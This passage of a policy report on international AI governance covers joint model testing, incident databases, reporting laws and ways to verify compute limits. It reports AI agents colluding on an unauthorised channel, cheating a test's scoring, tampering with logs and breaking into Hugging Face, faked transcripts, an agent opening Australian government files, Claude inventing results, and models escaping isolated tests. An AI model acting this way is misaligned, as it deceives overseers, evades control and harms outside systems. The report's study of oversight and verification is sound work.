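Adan and colleagues found no joint exercise published after July 2025. In 2026 the network worked on guidance instead, and at a July meeting in Seoul it completed its first document on best practice, which covers how to make evaluations comparable and how to draw out a model's full abilities (UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026)). The guidance addresses many of the faults that the exercises exposed, but nobody has yet used it in a published joint test. Governments also have no joint results for the models that raised the most concern in 2026, such as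 Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra.

### Testing in China

China has several testing programmes of its own. In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, published an assessment of Chinese and Western models in seven areas, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, and self-replication. The laboratory sorted the models into green, yellow and red zones and placed none in the red zone, but it could not rule out that most belonged in the yellow zone for biological and chemical risks. Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation based in Beijing, runs a platform that monitors the risks of leading models from China and abroad. The China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025, brings together existing Chinese institutions and is the nearest equivalent to a national institute, although at first it did more to represent those institutions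 abroad than to test models.

These programmes study many of the same dangers as Western institutes, but their scores are not directly comparable. The American and Singaporean teams' scores on simple arithmetic differed by 6.5 points until the teams had read each other's code. Unless Chinese and Western testers exchange code and transcripts, they cannot know how much of a difference in scores comes from the set-up. Their risk categories do not match either, since nobody has established whether a model in Shanghai's yellow zone would count as "high" or "critical" risk under OpenAI's framework. It is safer to compare how each side ranks the same models, because a difference in method that raises or lowers every score equally does not change the order. But some differences affect one model more than another, as the temperature tests showed.

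China's absence also weakens the network's findings about Chinese-language answers. Australia's institute graded the Mandarin answers, and a Canadian team graded the Cantonese ones by the laws and customs familiar to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. A Chinese official could reasonably question whether their judgments apply in China.

A Chinese institute could begin to close this gap without joining the network. The models in the multilingual exercise are open-weight and the prompts are public, so the institute could repeat the Mandarin test and publish its code and grades.

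There is some interest in cooperation. In *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, a report for the Chinese-led World Internet Conference, Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues (2025) list the network and its joint tests among the useful efforts so far, but want a system centred on the United Nations. In *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, Finlay (2026) proposes linking the network's institutes with the UN scientific panel, which might be easier for China to accept than joining a group the United States helped to found.

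### Sensitive tests and secure facilities

Critics can fairly object that joint tests have avoided the dangers an agreement would cover. The network has tested arithmetic, fraud and privacy, but has published no joint test on biological weapons. Its cyber tests used open-weight models and mostly public challenges. States have the same reasons as companies to keep tests of dangerous capabilities secret, and a realistic hacking test may also reveal which weaknesses a government knows about. Canada's institute generally recommends openness but would withhold data from chemical, biological, nuclear and cyber tests.

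Close allies have gone further. France let Britain run an internal French cyber test. Outside the network's exercises, the American and British institutes jointly tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024, before release, in areas including biology and hacking. But these governments already share intelligence, so their cooperation is weak evidence that rivals could do the same.

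For rivals, a more promising approach is a secure facility where one party can test another's model without either revealing its secrets. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), whose contributors include staff of both Chinese and Western testing bodies, list secure evaluation infrastructure among their research priorities. A test could work as follows:

1. Both parties inspect the computers and software, then disconnect them from every outside network.
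2. One party loads its model and the other loads its questions, both in encrypted form.
3. The computers run the test and release only a result that the parties agreed on beforehand, such as whether the score exceeded a limit.
4. Both parties watch as technicians erase or destroy the storage.

Chips that keep data encrypted while they process it could do part of this without a shared building. But each party would have to trust the company that designed the chip, and China might not trust an American one.

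The network's experience suggests that a secure facility would face two difficulties. The teams in the first exercise found their errors by reading each other's code and transcripts, which the facility would hide. Teams could avoid this problem by rehearsing with harmless questions and open records, then changing only the questions, much as seismologists practised on earthquakes. Grading is a harder problem. If automated judges miss half of the harmful answers, the facility would suit hacking tasks with a clear end point better than open-ended questions about biology, which might need human graders vetted by both governments.

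The facility would also have to contain the model. In an open letter in October 2026, about 400 scientists called for developers to keep frontier models disconnected from outside networks at first, under independent oversight, and for an international body to set containment standards. The letter came after models had escaped from poorly isolated tests and broken into outside systems (Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026)). A site built to such standards would meet many of the requirements for joint testing, although the letter does not propose shared tests.

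Finlay cites CERN, the European physics laboratory, as proof that nations can share scientific infrastructure, but CERN's members do not have to hide their equipment from one another. Rival countries sharing a secure AI facility would first argue over who hosts it, because the host would have the best chance to tamper with the machines. They could instead build matching sites in two countries and run every test at both. They would also need to agree on who may publish. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant in a joint test have direct access to the model, lead at least one part of the work and have clear rights to publish.

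## Evidence from real incidents

An incident, whether it caused harm or was a near miss, shows that a failure can happen outside the laboratory. Even a carefully run joint test between governments leaves room to doubt that. Incidents also reveal failures that no tester thought to look for.

In other respects, incidents are weaker evidence than controlled studies. Investigators rarely know how often people used the same system without harm, so they usually cannot calculate a rate of harm. Many incidents go unreported. Even when one becomes public, it may be unclear which system was involved, who was directing it and how much the AI contributed.

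### A twentyfold rise in recorded incidents

In their report for the World Internet Conference, Zeng and colleagues support their case for a UN-centred system with data from the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, in which recorded incidents rose from about 400 to over 7,900 between 2019 and 2024. They call this growth exponential, but the data do not show that AI became twenty times as harmful. It is encouraging that a Chinese-led conference used data from an organisation to which China does not belong.

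OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how the monitor now gathers cases:

1. A news service, Event Registry, processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening into an event.
2. Language models sort about 1,000 AI-related events a day into incidents, where AI led to harm, hazards, where it plausibly could have, and unrelated news.
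3. The models classify the individual articles in the same way, and the event takes the most common label.
4. Another model compares each new case with similar ones in the database and merges those that seem to match.

The OECD does not independently verify the articles, and it sorts them with OpenAI models, so a rival government might ask how well those models classify news about OpenAI. The monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, and later ones are likely to become separate entries. A lawsuit filed months after an accident can therefore count as a second incident. The method also changed in November 2024, and the OECD has been relabelling older cases to match. The monitor's description gives two different daily averages for incidents and hazards, about 10 in one place and about 30 in another.

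Even a monitor without these faults would count three things at once:

recorded incidents = amount of use × harm per use × share of harms recorded.

Very different changes in these factors can produce the same twentyfold rise, as these hypothetical cases show:

| Amount of use | Harm per use | Share recorded | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| × 20 | unchanged | unchanged | × 20 |
| × 5 | unchanged | × 4 | × 20 |
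| × 10 | halved | × 4 | × 20 |
| × 2 | × 5 | × 2 | × 20 |

In the third case AI becomes twice as safe per use while the count rises twentyfold.

Some evidence suggests that news coverage explains much of the rise in incidents. In a conference talk in January, OECD (2026) reported that the number of incidents was increasing but that their share of all the AI news events it detected was stable. AI could still have become more harmful per use, since growth in news about products and investment may have kept that share stable.

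### Separating harm from use

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate these factors for one kind of harm. It estimates how often a chatbot encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, when people in the United States sought its support about suicide or self-harm.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the OECD monitor | 8 | 77 | × 9.6 |
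| Individual cases after removing duplicates and general articles | 1 | 3 | × 3 |
| Estimated conversations seeking support | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Estimated conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Share with a harmful response | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |

The entries in the monitor suggest that the problem grew almost tenfold. The researchers estimate, however, that the number of harmful responses rose by about 70%, while the risk in any one conversation fell by almost half. Both findings matter to a regulator, because chatbots may have become safer while harming more people in total.

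These estimates are rough because they rely on figures OpenAI published about its own users and models, and assume that other companies' chatbots perform similarly. Allowing for this uncertainty, Mengesha and colleagues estimated a probability of about 59% that use had grown but harm per conversation had not. They gave a 10% probability to a worsening trend and treated the rest as unclear. They could not classify the trend for cyberattacks and deepfake scams, partly because attackers do not report failed attempts.

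Self-driving cars are a rare case in which incidents can be measured against reliable data on use. California requires companies that test them to report every collision within ten days and their total mileage every year. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the collision reports with the AI Incident Database, which is built mainly from news articles that volunteers submit. The correlation between the two monthly counts was 0.123, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Allowing for delays in reporting raised it only to 0.199.

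Journalists ignore minor collisions that companies must report, which explains part of this mismatch. Even so, the news-based count was a poor guide to monthly changes in the number of collisions. Over the four years with mileage data, the number of incidents in the database stayed flat while incidents per million miles appeared to fall, although the fall was not statistically significant.

Deaths per passenger mile in aviation have fallen 81-fold since 1970, according to the AI Incident Database. Calculating an equivalent rate for AI agents would require knowing how many tasks they carry out, and mostly only the companies that run them know that.

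### The harms that databases miss

Counts of reported AI incidents can overstate the growth of harm while still missing most of it. An incident enters a database only if someone notices the harm, recognises that AI played a part, records it and tells a journalist or an authority, and the database then picks up the report. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) notes that public attention pushes the count up, while individual failures may attract less coverage as AI becomes routine. It judges under-reporting to be much the larger effect.

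Incident records miss some kinds of cases more than others. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, warns that its mostly English-language sources probably under-represent some regions, and that slow harms such as emotional dependence rarely produce an event to report. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) links OpenAI to more incidents than any company that files with the US securities regulator, except Alphabet. This partly reflects how many people use OpenAI's products and how closely the English-language press follows the company. Ranking countries by recorded incidents would therefore mostly penalise those with a free press and popular AI products.

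The incidents that matter most for an agreement may be even less visible. Mengesha and colleagues note that governments suppress some terrorism-related cases for national security reasons. Developers may have detailed records of what their systems did, but *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that outsiders cannot analyse an incident or hold anyone accountable while those records stay inside the company. Negotiators may therefore learn more from a few well-investigated cases than from thousands of news reports.

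### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, OpenAI did not find until four days later that its own agents were probably responsible.

OpenAI then let outsiders investigate. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI for a total of six days, according to their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which beSpacific reposted. METR took no payment, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

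The investigators found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Summarising the findings, Greenblatt (2026) writes that the agents found a way to cheat on every task in the test within four hours. They then worked together for days to make the scoring system accept their cheating, and tried to tamper with its logs.

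According to The Decoder, OpenAI had reported that its agents broke in to steal the test's solutions, but the outside investigation concluded that they were mainly trying to understand how the scoring system worked. Hiding the answers more carefully would not stop an agent with that goal. The investigators also found that 7% of the transcripts they examined were fake, so even a government with full access to an agent's records could not assume they were genuine.

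Another state could check only part of this account. Hugging Face's own records could confirm when the intruders entered and what they reached, but only OpenAI's records could show what the agents wrote to one another and what instructions they had received. OpenAI also decided that the incident covered 7 to 13 July, and it could redact the report. The investigators state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. To rely on that statement, a Chinese official would have to trust METR and Redwood, two American organisations that worked on OpenAI's premises.

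The investigation was still more independent than most. Its findings embarrassed OpenAI, which had little reason to invent such figures. Its main weakness is that it depended on OpenAI's consent. AI investigators have no right of access comparable to that of air accident investigators, who in many countries have legal powers to secure wreckage and recordings, interview witnesses and publish their conclusions without the airline's approval. If the aircraft was built in another country, that country can usually take part as well.

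METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the root causes of the most serious ones, ideally through independent researchers. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies, so the Hugging Face case is unusual because outsiders examined it so closely, not because agents misbehaved.

### An Australian portal and an espionage campaign

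In another case, an OpenAI agent opened files on an Australian government portal, and Australia learned of it only months later. The delay matters more here than the amount of damage. Australia could check OpenAI's account against its own server logs only if it still had them, and many organisations delete routine logs after a few months. Even then, the logs would not show why the agent opened the files, whether it copied them elsewhere or whether it did the same in other countries. An affected state needs to learn of an incident quickly so that it can preserve its own evidence and ask the developer to preserve the rest.

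Attribution is harder still when a person directs the AI. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group using its Claude model had targeted about 30 organisations for espionage and broken into a few of them. The company estimated that AI had carried out 80–90% of the work, and said it was highly confident that the Chinese state backed the group. Chinese officials denied involvement.

Several security researchers outside Anthropic also doubted that AI had worked with so little human help. They complained that the company had not published the technical traces that defenders normally use to recognise an attacker. Anthropic acknowledged that Claude had exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented results during the campaign.

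The report made three separate claims, and each needs different evidence:

| Claim | Who could check it |
|---|---|
| Intruders entered the organisations' systems | The victims, from their own records |
| Claude did most of the work | Anthropic, or anyone it allowed to read the conversations |
| The Chinese state backed the group | Intelligence agencies, with information they rarely publish |

Anthropic did not name the victims, so outsiders could not ask them to confirm even the first claim. The report may still be accurate. Publishing more could have exposed the victims or helped other attackers, and companies and governments often attribute cyberattacks without releasing all their evidence. But an accused state has strong reasons to reject a private company's judgement, especially if the company is based in a rival country.

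An agreement could still use such a case if investigators separated claims about what the model did from claims about who was responsible. Chinese and American experts might agree on how far an AI model can automate an intrusion, which also matters to China's defences, without agreeing on who ordered this one. A neutral team could examine the conversations and confirm how much of the work the model did, leaving governments to decide who was to blame.

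### What developers must report

Laws could make incident evidence more complete, but the existing ones cover few cases. As of May 2026, only the European Union, California and New York had passed laws that require AI-specific incident reports, according to Mengesha and colleagues, and New York's does not apply until 2027. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, compare these laws with the voluntary framework that the OECD published in 2025:

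| | What counts | Events without harm | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights | Not included | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 for other cases |
| California's SB 53 | Tampering with or theft of a frontier model's weights, or loss of control, if it causes death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | Only the deception cases | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
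| OECD framework | Harm to health, property, communities or the environment; disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of rights | Separate category of "hazards" | None |

The EU deadlines shown apply to high-risk systems, such as some used in medicine or hiring, and the EU has postponed the requirements for these systems until at least December 2027. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models report separately to the EU's AI Office. New York has adopted California's definition of an incident. An earlier version of New York's law would have tied incidents to much larger harms, such as 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage.

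China has no AI-specific duty of this kind. Its general rules on cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025, require network operators to report serious cases within hours. These rules would cover an AI-assisted attack on a Chinese network, but they do not require developers to report dangerous model behavior that causes no network incident.

None of the three cases fits these definitions neatly. California's law covers unauthorised access to a model's weights, but not a model's unauthorised access to someone else's computers. Loss of control counts only if someone dies or is injured. The Hugging Face agents tried to tamper with logs, which might fall under the clause on deception. But that clause excludes tests designed to elicit the behaviour and requires a materially increased risk of catastrophe, so whether it applies is debatable. Under the EU's definition, an agent that opened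 government files would count only if this led to one of the listed harms, such as a breach of privacy rights.

The reports also may not reach the countries that need them. Mengesha and colleagues note that EU reports go to different authorities, which have no mandate to combine or publish them. They add that the two American states do not require public disclosure. If a developer had told California about the Australian files, Australia would still have depended on Californian officials to pass on the news.

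Researchers disagree about how much wider the duties should be. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, proposes mandatory reports of all incidents and near misses. This would reveal warning signs before anyone is hurt, as near-miss reports do in other high-risk industries, but it could also overwhelm regulators with trivial cases. For an agreement on frontier models, a reasonable compromise would be to require reports of any event in which a model entered an outside system without permission or evaded its developer's controls, whether or not it did harm.

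### What a common report form would need

Existing forms collect different information because the organisations that wrote them disagree about what a report is for. The European Commission's draft form focuses on identifying the product and leaves a definitive explanation of the cause to the final report. The OECD asks from the start whether the AI was a direct cause or a contributing factor, and whether the problem lay in the data, the model or the way people used it. CSET wants more technical documents. The Commission asks mainly about harm to users, while the OECD also asks about harm to groups such as children and businesses.

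Regulators could keep these differences and still agree on a short set of shared fields. The problems with incident counts and the three cases suggest the following:

- **One event, one record.** The form needs a reference number and a rule for when repeated failures count as one incident, so that a later lawsuit or a second country's report does not create a new case.
- **Defined dates.** The Commission asks for an end date without making clear whether this means when someone fixed the system or when the harm stopped. The form should define each date, including when the developer discovered the incident and when it told those affected, and mark each one as known, estimated or unknown.
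- **The exact system.** This means the model's version, its tools and permissions, and whether it was in public use, internal use or a test.
- **Actual and possible harm, in separate fields.** Governments that count only actual harm could then use the same data as those that also count near misses.
- **Amount of use.** The developer should state how many conversations, tasks or hours the system had completed over the same period, so that others can calculate a rate.
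- **The source of each claim.** A reader needs to know whether the victim, the developer or an outside investigator established a fact, how confident they are, and who else may inspect the evidence.

Companies would probably resist the last two fields most. Usage figures are commercially valuable, and a company that describes its evidence may reveal weaknesses in its systems or private information about its users. Regulators could let companies report usage in broad ranges and place sensitive evidence in a confidential annex. Because a company that must explain everything at once will either delay or guess, regulators could also ask for a few facts within days and the cause later.

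Companies will also miss some incidents even with a good form. In a study of AI cloud services that Sidhu and colleagues cite, people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents. A shared system should therefore accept reports from victims and researchers as well as developers.

For rival states, the most useful first step may be a short notice to any government whose systems a model has entered. The notice would identify the model, the dates and the systems affected, and commit the developer to preserving its records. The incident channel that the United States and China announced in September 2026 could carry these notices, and either government could secure its own evidence without first accepting the other's explanation.

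## Research on whether compliance can be checked

Incident reports reach governments after something has gone wrong. A government that had agreed to limit AI would also want to know, while it still had time to respond, whether its rivals were keeping to the limit. Researchers have proposed many ways to check this, but few exist even as prototypes.

### What inspectors could check

Researchers have studied a limit on large training runs more than any other promise states could make. The amount of computing in a run depends on how many chips it uses, how fast they work and how long they run, so a very large run needs a large physical installation. States could also promise to keep their AI chips at declared sites and use them only for declared work.

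If states promised to test models before release, inspectors would have to confirm that the developer released the same model it had tested. A cryptographic hash, a short string calculated from a file, can help. Any change to the file produces a different string, so matching hashes show that two copies of a model are identical without revealing the model itself.

A promise to protect a model's weights is harder to check. Inspectors can examine locks, access rules and the data leaving a building, but these checks don't prove that nobody has already copied the weights.

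*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, divides verification into confirming that what a state declares is true and confirming that it has left nothing out. Inspections are less useful for finding omissions, because a state will show inspectors only the sites it admits to having.

### How many chips a large training run needs

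The number of chips a run needs is its total operations divided by the operations one chip can complete in the time available. The reporting threshold in President Biden's executive order is 10²⁶ operations. A chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second completes about 3.1 × 10²¹ in 90 days, so a run at the threshold needs about 32,000 chips to finish in that time. At 1.4 kilowatts each, the chips draw about 45 megawatts.

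Developers also keep finding ways to get the same result with less computing. If algorithms become three times more efficient each year, the requirements fall quickly:

| Years from now | Operations for the same result | Chips over 90 days | Power | Chips over a full year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 32,000 | 45 MW | 7,900 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 10,700 | 15 MW | 2,600 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 3,600 | 5 MW | 880 |
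| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 1,200 | 1.7 MW | 290 |

A 45-megawatt site needs its own heavy power supply and cooling, which are hard to hide, but a 1.7-megawatt site could pass for an ordinary commercial building. A state could also spread the original run over seven sites of about 5,000 chips each, if it could train efficiently across them.

How much this matters depends on the agreement's aim. If the aim is to stop anyone from getting far ahead, a run on 1,200 chips may be harmless in three years, because honest developers will have more advanced models by then. But if the aim is to keep a particular ability out of reach, such as carrying out a serious cyberattack, governments would have to keep lowering the limit and monitor smaller sites.

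### Counting and inspecting chips

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, recommends tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centres. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips. Each new chip would enter a register when it left the factory, and its owner would report every sale or move. Inspectors would visit declared sites and check a random sample of chips, using cameras and seals to deter anyone from moving chips between visits.

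Sampling works well for chips on the register. If 1,200 of a site's 100,000 chips had disappeared, a check of 300 random positions would have about a 97% chance of finding at least one missing. Sampling would not find chips that were never registered. Millions of AI chips were already in use when Scher and Thiergart wrote, and they knew of no central record of them, so the first inventory would be incomplete. Counting chips also does not reveal what they are computing.

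Scher and Thiergart judge that a register of AI chips would be highly feasible within a year. Inspectors already count and monitor equipment under nuclear agreements, but a full system for doing this with AI chips is still a proposal.

A chip could also report its location by replying to servers around the world and signing each reply with a secret key. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds puts the chip no more than 1,500 km from the server. The weak point is that anyone who extracted the key could make another device answer in the chip's place. Scher and Thiergart consider the method technically simple but expect a version secure against a determined state to take at least two years.

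### Satellites and power sensors

Satellites, which governments have long used in arms control, can reveal that a state is building data centres, but not what the chips inside are computing. Scher and Thiergart think searching for data centres may work if the concern is sites with more than 50,000 chips. Even the first run in the example uses fewer chips than that.

Sensors inside a declared data centre can reveal more, because a chip's power draw changes with the task it is running. Some detectors learn from examples to distinguish AI training from permitted work. In two 2026 studies, such detectors recognised training with 97–98% accuracy, but their detection rate fell as low as 43% when training was disguised in some ways not included in those examples.

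*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) summarises those results and tests an alternative. Kimpson clamped a sensor around the supply cable of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of current. His detector learned only the current patterns of permitted work and flagged anything else. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. It also caught all 188 periods of training hidden among permitted work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

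This is a promising prototype, but a real data centre would be much harder to monitor. If each of 32,000 chips had its own sensor, and each sensor gave false alarms at the same rate, inspectors would receive about 3,600 false alarms an hour. That rate is unreliable because it is based on a single false alarm, but it suggests that inspectors would have to combine signals from many chips before investigating. Kimpson also used a small model, and the disguises did not adapt to the detector.

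The detector also depends on an honest recording of the permitted work. When Kimpson mixed a little training into that recording, the detector missed hidden training. Inspectors could check for such failures by running their own training job, but this exposed only some of them.

### Hardware records and repeated computations

To learn what a chip computed, inspectors need records that the operator cannot falsify. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describe two possible sources. Some leading chips already offer "confidential computing", which protects data while the chip processes it and can certify which code ran. Separate devices on the data centre's network could instead record the traffic between machines. Either way, a check would go roughly like this:

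1. While the work runs, the chip or network device calculates hashes of the data, code and model, and sends inspectors only the hashes.
2. The inspectors later pick some of the hashes at random and ask for the work behind them.
3. The operator sends the original data to a neutral data centre, similar to the secure facility proposed for joint tests.
4. Computers there confirm that the data match the hashes, repeat the calculation, and report only whether it was as declared and within the rules.

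Inspectors could check a random sample of records instead of repeating everything. If a share *p* of the records is false and inspectors check *k* at random, the chance of catching at least one false record is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* that 3,200 checks would give a 96% chance of catching an operator who falsified one record in a thousand, however many records there were.

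AI systems do not always give exactly the same output when they repeat a calculation, so inspectors would have to allow small differences. An operator might hide information in those differences.

Repeating samples also misses work that was never recorded, so inspectors would need to compare the declared work with the site's total capacity. A site with 100,000 chips has 216 million chip-hours available in 90 days. The example's first run takes about 69 million, or 32% of the total. Three years later, the more efficient run takes 2.6 million, or 1.2%. Inspectors who could account for 95% of the chip-hours would rule out the first run but not the second.

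Cankaya and colleagues have designed a gateway to record all the data that enters or leaves a data centre. An optical splitter would let the operator see everything the gateway sends to the inspectors, so neither side would have to trust a processor the other controls. They estimate that developing a demonstration device would cost about as much as a small engineering team for a few months, but they have not built one. The gateway would not directly stop secret training, but it would make the results harder to take out of the data centre. Someone would still have to check the building for hidden connections.

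A simpler measure is to restrict the flow of data between groups of chips. Scher and Thiergart give the example of groups of 128 chips with fast internal links and very slow external ones. These groups could answer users' questions, which requires little data to move between groups, but could not efficiently join a large training run, which requires constant exchange. Scher and Thiergart think minor changes to existing technology would be enough to impose this limit.

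### Reports from staff

Engineers and managers may know about a violation that no instrument detects, such as an unregistered site. An agreement could give them a confidential way to contact inspectors, legal protection and perhaps a reward. Inspectors could also interview staff and look for inconsistencies.

Relying on insiders to report violations needs no new technology, but it is less reliable against a state that chooses loyal people or threatens their families. Suppose each person who knows of a secret project has an independent 2% chance of reporting it. The chance of at least one report is 87% with 100 such people, but only 18% with ten. As training runs need fewer chips, they may also need fewer people.

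Whistleblower programmes already exist in many fields, and California's SB 53 protects certain employees of frontier developers who report catastrophic risks. But those employees report within the company or to their own country's authorities. Under a treaty, they might have to speak to inspectors whom a rival government helped appoint, and their own government could regard that as treason.

### How ready the methods are

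The three feasibility reviews broadly agree on which methods could work, but not on how soon:

| | Scher and Thiergart (MIRI) | Harack and colleagues (Oxford) | Baker and colleagues (RAND) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New security features in AI chips | At least two years for secure location checks | Several years, with no obvious solution to some problems | Unsolved technical problems and severe security challenges |
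| Devices added beside chips or on networks | One to two years to develop one type, then about a year to produce and fit it | Perhaps only several months of focused work | Suitable for existing chips, but still open to evasion |
| Reports and interviews | Likely to be effective | Quick to set up, but too unreliable to rely on alone | Ready to use, with uncertain effectiveness |
| Satellites and other outside observation | Helpful, but not a sufficient basis for an agreement | Useful for checking that declarations are complete | Satellite images as a supplement |

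Estimates of how long added devices would take to be ready differ partly because they cover different things. Scher and Thiergart include a tamper-proof case and the work of fitting it to existing chips, while Harack and colleagues give the shortest time in which a narrow-purpose device might be ready. The longer estimate seems a safer basis for planning, because nobody has tried to install such devices across a large data centre whose operator wants to defeat them.

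Harack and colleagues conclude that states cannot verify rules on data-centre computing today but could do so after five years of serious effort. They are much less hopeful about verifying detailed rules for AI-enabled weapons. Baker and colleagues expect that six largely independent methods, including interviews, whistleblowers and national intelligence, could eventually be used to check one another. Their analysis covers computing on thousands of chips for several months, so a run on 1,200 chips might fall outside it.

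The reviews appeared before the power-sensor results of 2026, which make sensors more credible. The reviews also call for a trusted data centre, a complete chip register and tests against a hostile state, and the new results provide none of these. However, verification does not have to be perfect. In the earlier two-state example, a government that put the risk of disaster at 20% needed to be only a little over two-thirds confident that its rival would show restraint.

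### When inspection reveals too much

A state that intends to comply may still refuse inspections, because inspections thorough enough to confirm compliance may also reveal how to attack or outcompete it. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, regard this as the main obstacle to limits on weapons. They argue that fear of cheating alone cannot explain why agreements are so rare, because a state could prove its compliance by opening its sites.

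Their model has one state that might arm in secret and another that tries to detect it. If we leave out the discount on future payoffs, a deal without inspections can hold only when

[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ *λG* − *k*.

Here *λ* is the chance that a secret attempt to arm succeeds in a given period, and *τ* is the chance that the other state detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. *S* is the total value the deal saves by avoiding arming or conflict. *G* is what the cheat gains from success compared with an ordinary collapse of the deal, and *k* is the cost of trying. The left side is the cheat's expected loss, and the right side is its expected gain.

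Suppose *λ* is 0.1, *G* is 60, *k* is 1 and *S* is 10. Cheating then brings an expected gain of 5. If the other state has a 30% chance of detecting it, the expected loss is 3.7, so the deal fails. Inspections that raised this chance to 80% would increase the loss to 8.2, enough to deter cheating.

But inspections can also reduce *S*, because an inspecting state that learns things that would help it in a conflict has less to lose from breaking the deal. If *S* fell to 5, the expected loss from cheating would be only 4.1 and the deal would fail again. The states could then reach an agreement only if they found a way to check compliance without learning so much else.

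Coe and Vaynman find this problem in three periods. After the Gulf War, Iraq obstructed inspectors because it believed the United States would use what they learned to overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses, but limits on large warships succeeded because spies could check compliance. During the Cold War, most agreements covered weapons that each superpower could monitor by itself.

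AI appears to be a difficult case. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) explains that states need more intrusive inspections, or better intelligence, when civilian and military uses of a technology are hard to tell apart. The same chips can serve a chatbot company and an intelligence agency on the same day. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) points out that inspectors checking the size of a training run might also learn how quickly a state can mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do national-security work.

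### How far technology can reduce the exposure

Hashes and a neutral data centre would protect the contents of a computation, including the model and its training data, and inspectors would receive only a verdict. This answers a large part of Coe and Vaynman's objection if the hardware is secure. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could withstand an attack by a leading state. Cankaya and colleagues' gateway avoids the need for a jointly trusted chip where inspectors collect the hashes, but the neutral data centre would still have to process the original data, so it would hold some of both countries' most valuable secrets in one place.

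The technical methods do less to hide how much computing a state has and when it uses it. A complete chip register also lists a rival's computing resources. A power sensor sensitive enough to recognise training may also reveal other work. Earlier studies that Kimpson cites used power signatures to identify programs on supercomputers.

Better analysis could make states more reluctant to share even limited data. A series of simple compliance reports might reveal how often a laboratory runs large experiments, and a rival could store the reports until it had AI good enough to extract more from them. Daley describes a cycle in which a state that fears spying restricts access, the other state becomes less certain, and its politicians demand more intrusive checks.

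He proposes that inspected states should be able to verify what a monitoring system collected, kept and disclosed. Researchers have begun to measure how much information leaks in six limited verification tasks, but not in a whole system under attack by a state.

Military data centres would be the hardest to include. Leaving them out would make an agreement easier to accept but give each side an obvious place to cheat. Harack and colleagues suggest keeping AI facilities away from other sensitive equipment, so that inspectors could visit the facilities without seeing that equipment. This would protect information about the rest of the base, but not about the AI work itself.

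Daley also considers a more modest agreement, in which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance and let monitors check them, without limiting how powerful their models could become. Each country would get some warning of the other's progress. But a state that expected its lead to become permanent would have little reason to join, however good the monitoring was.

### How an agreement would end

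States may also hesitate to accept a limit if they do not know when it will end. In the July workshop paper *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) examines a hypothetical treaty between China and the members of NATO that caps training computation. None of the past treaties he surveyed set specific criteria for ending once its purpose had been achieved. Their exit provisions mainly dealt with states that wanted to leave early.

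Finke rates seven ways to decide when to relax or end the cap. "Accuracy" in his ratings is how well a condition reflects whether AI has become safer to develop:

| Condition | Accuracy | Ease of verification | Protection of sovereignty |
|---|---|---|---|
| No condition for relaxing the cap | Medium | High | Low |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High |
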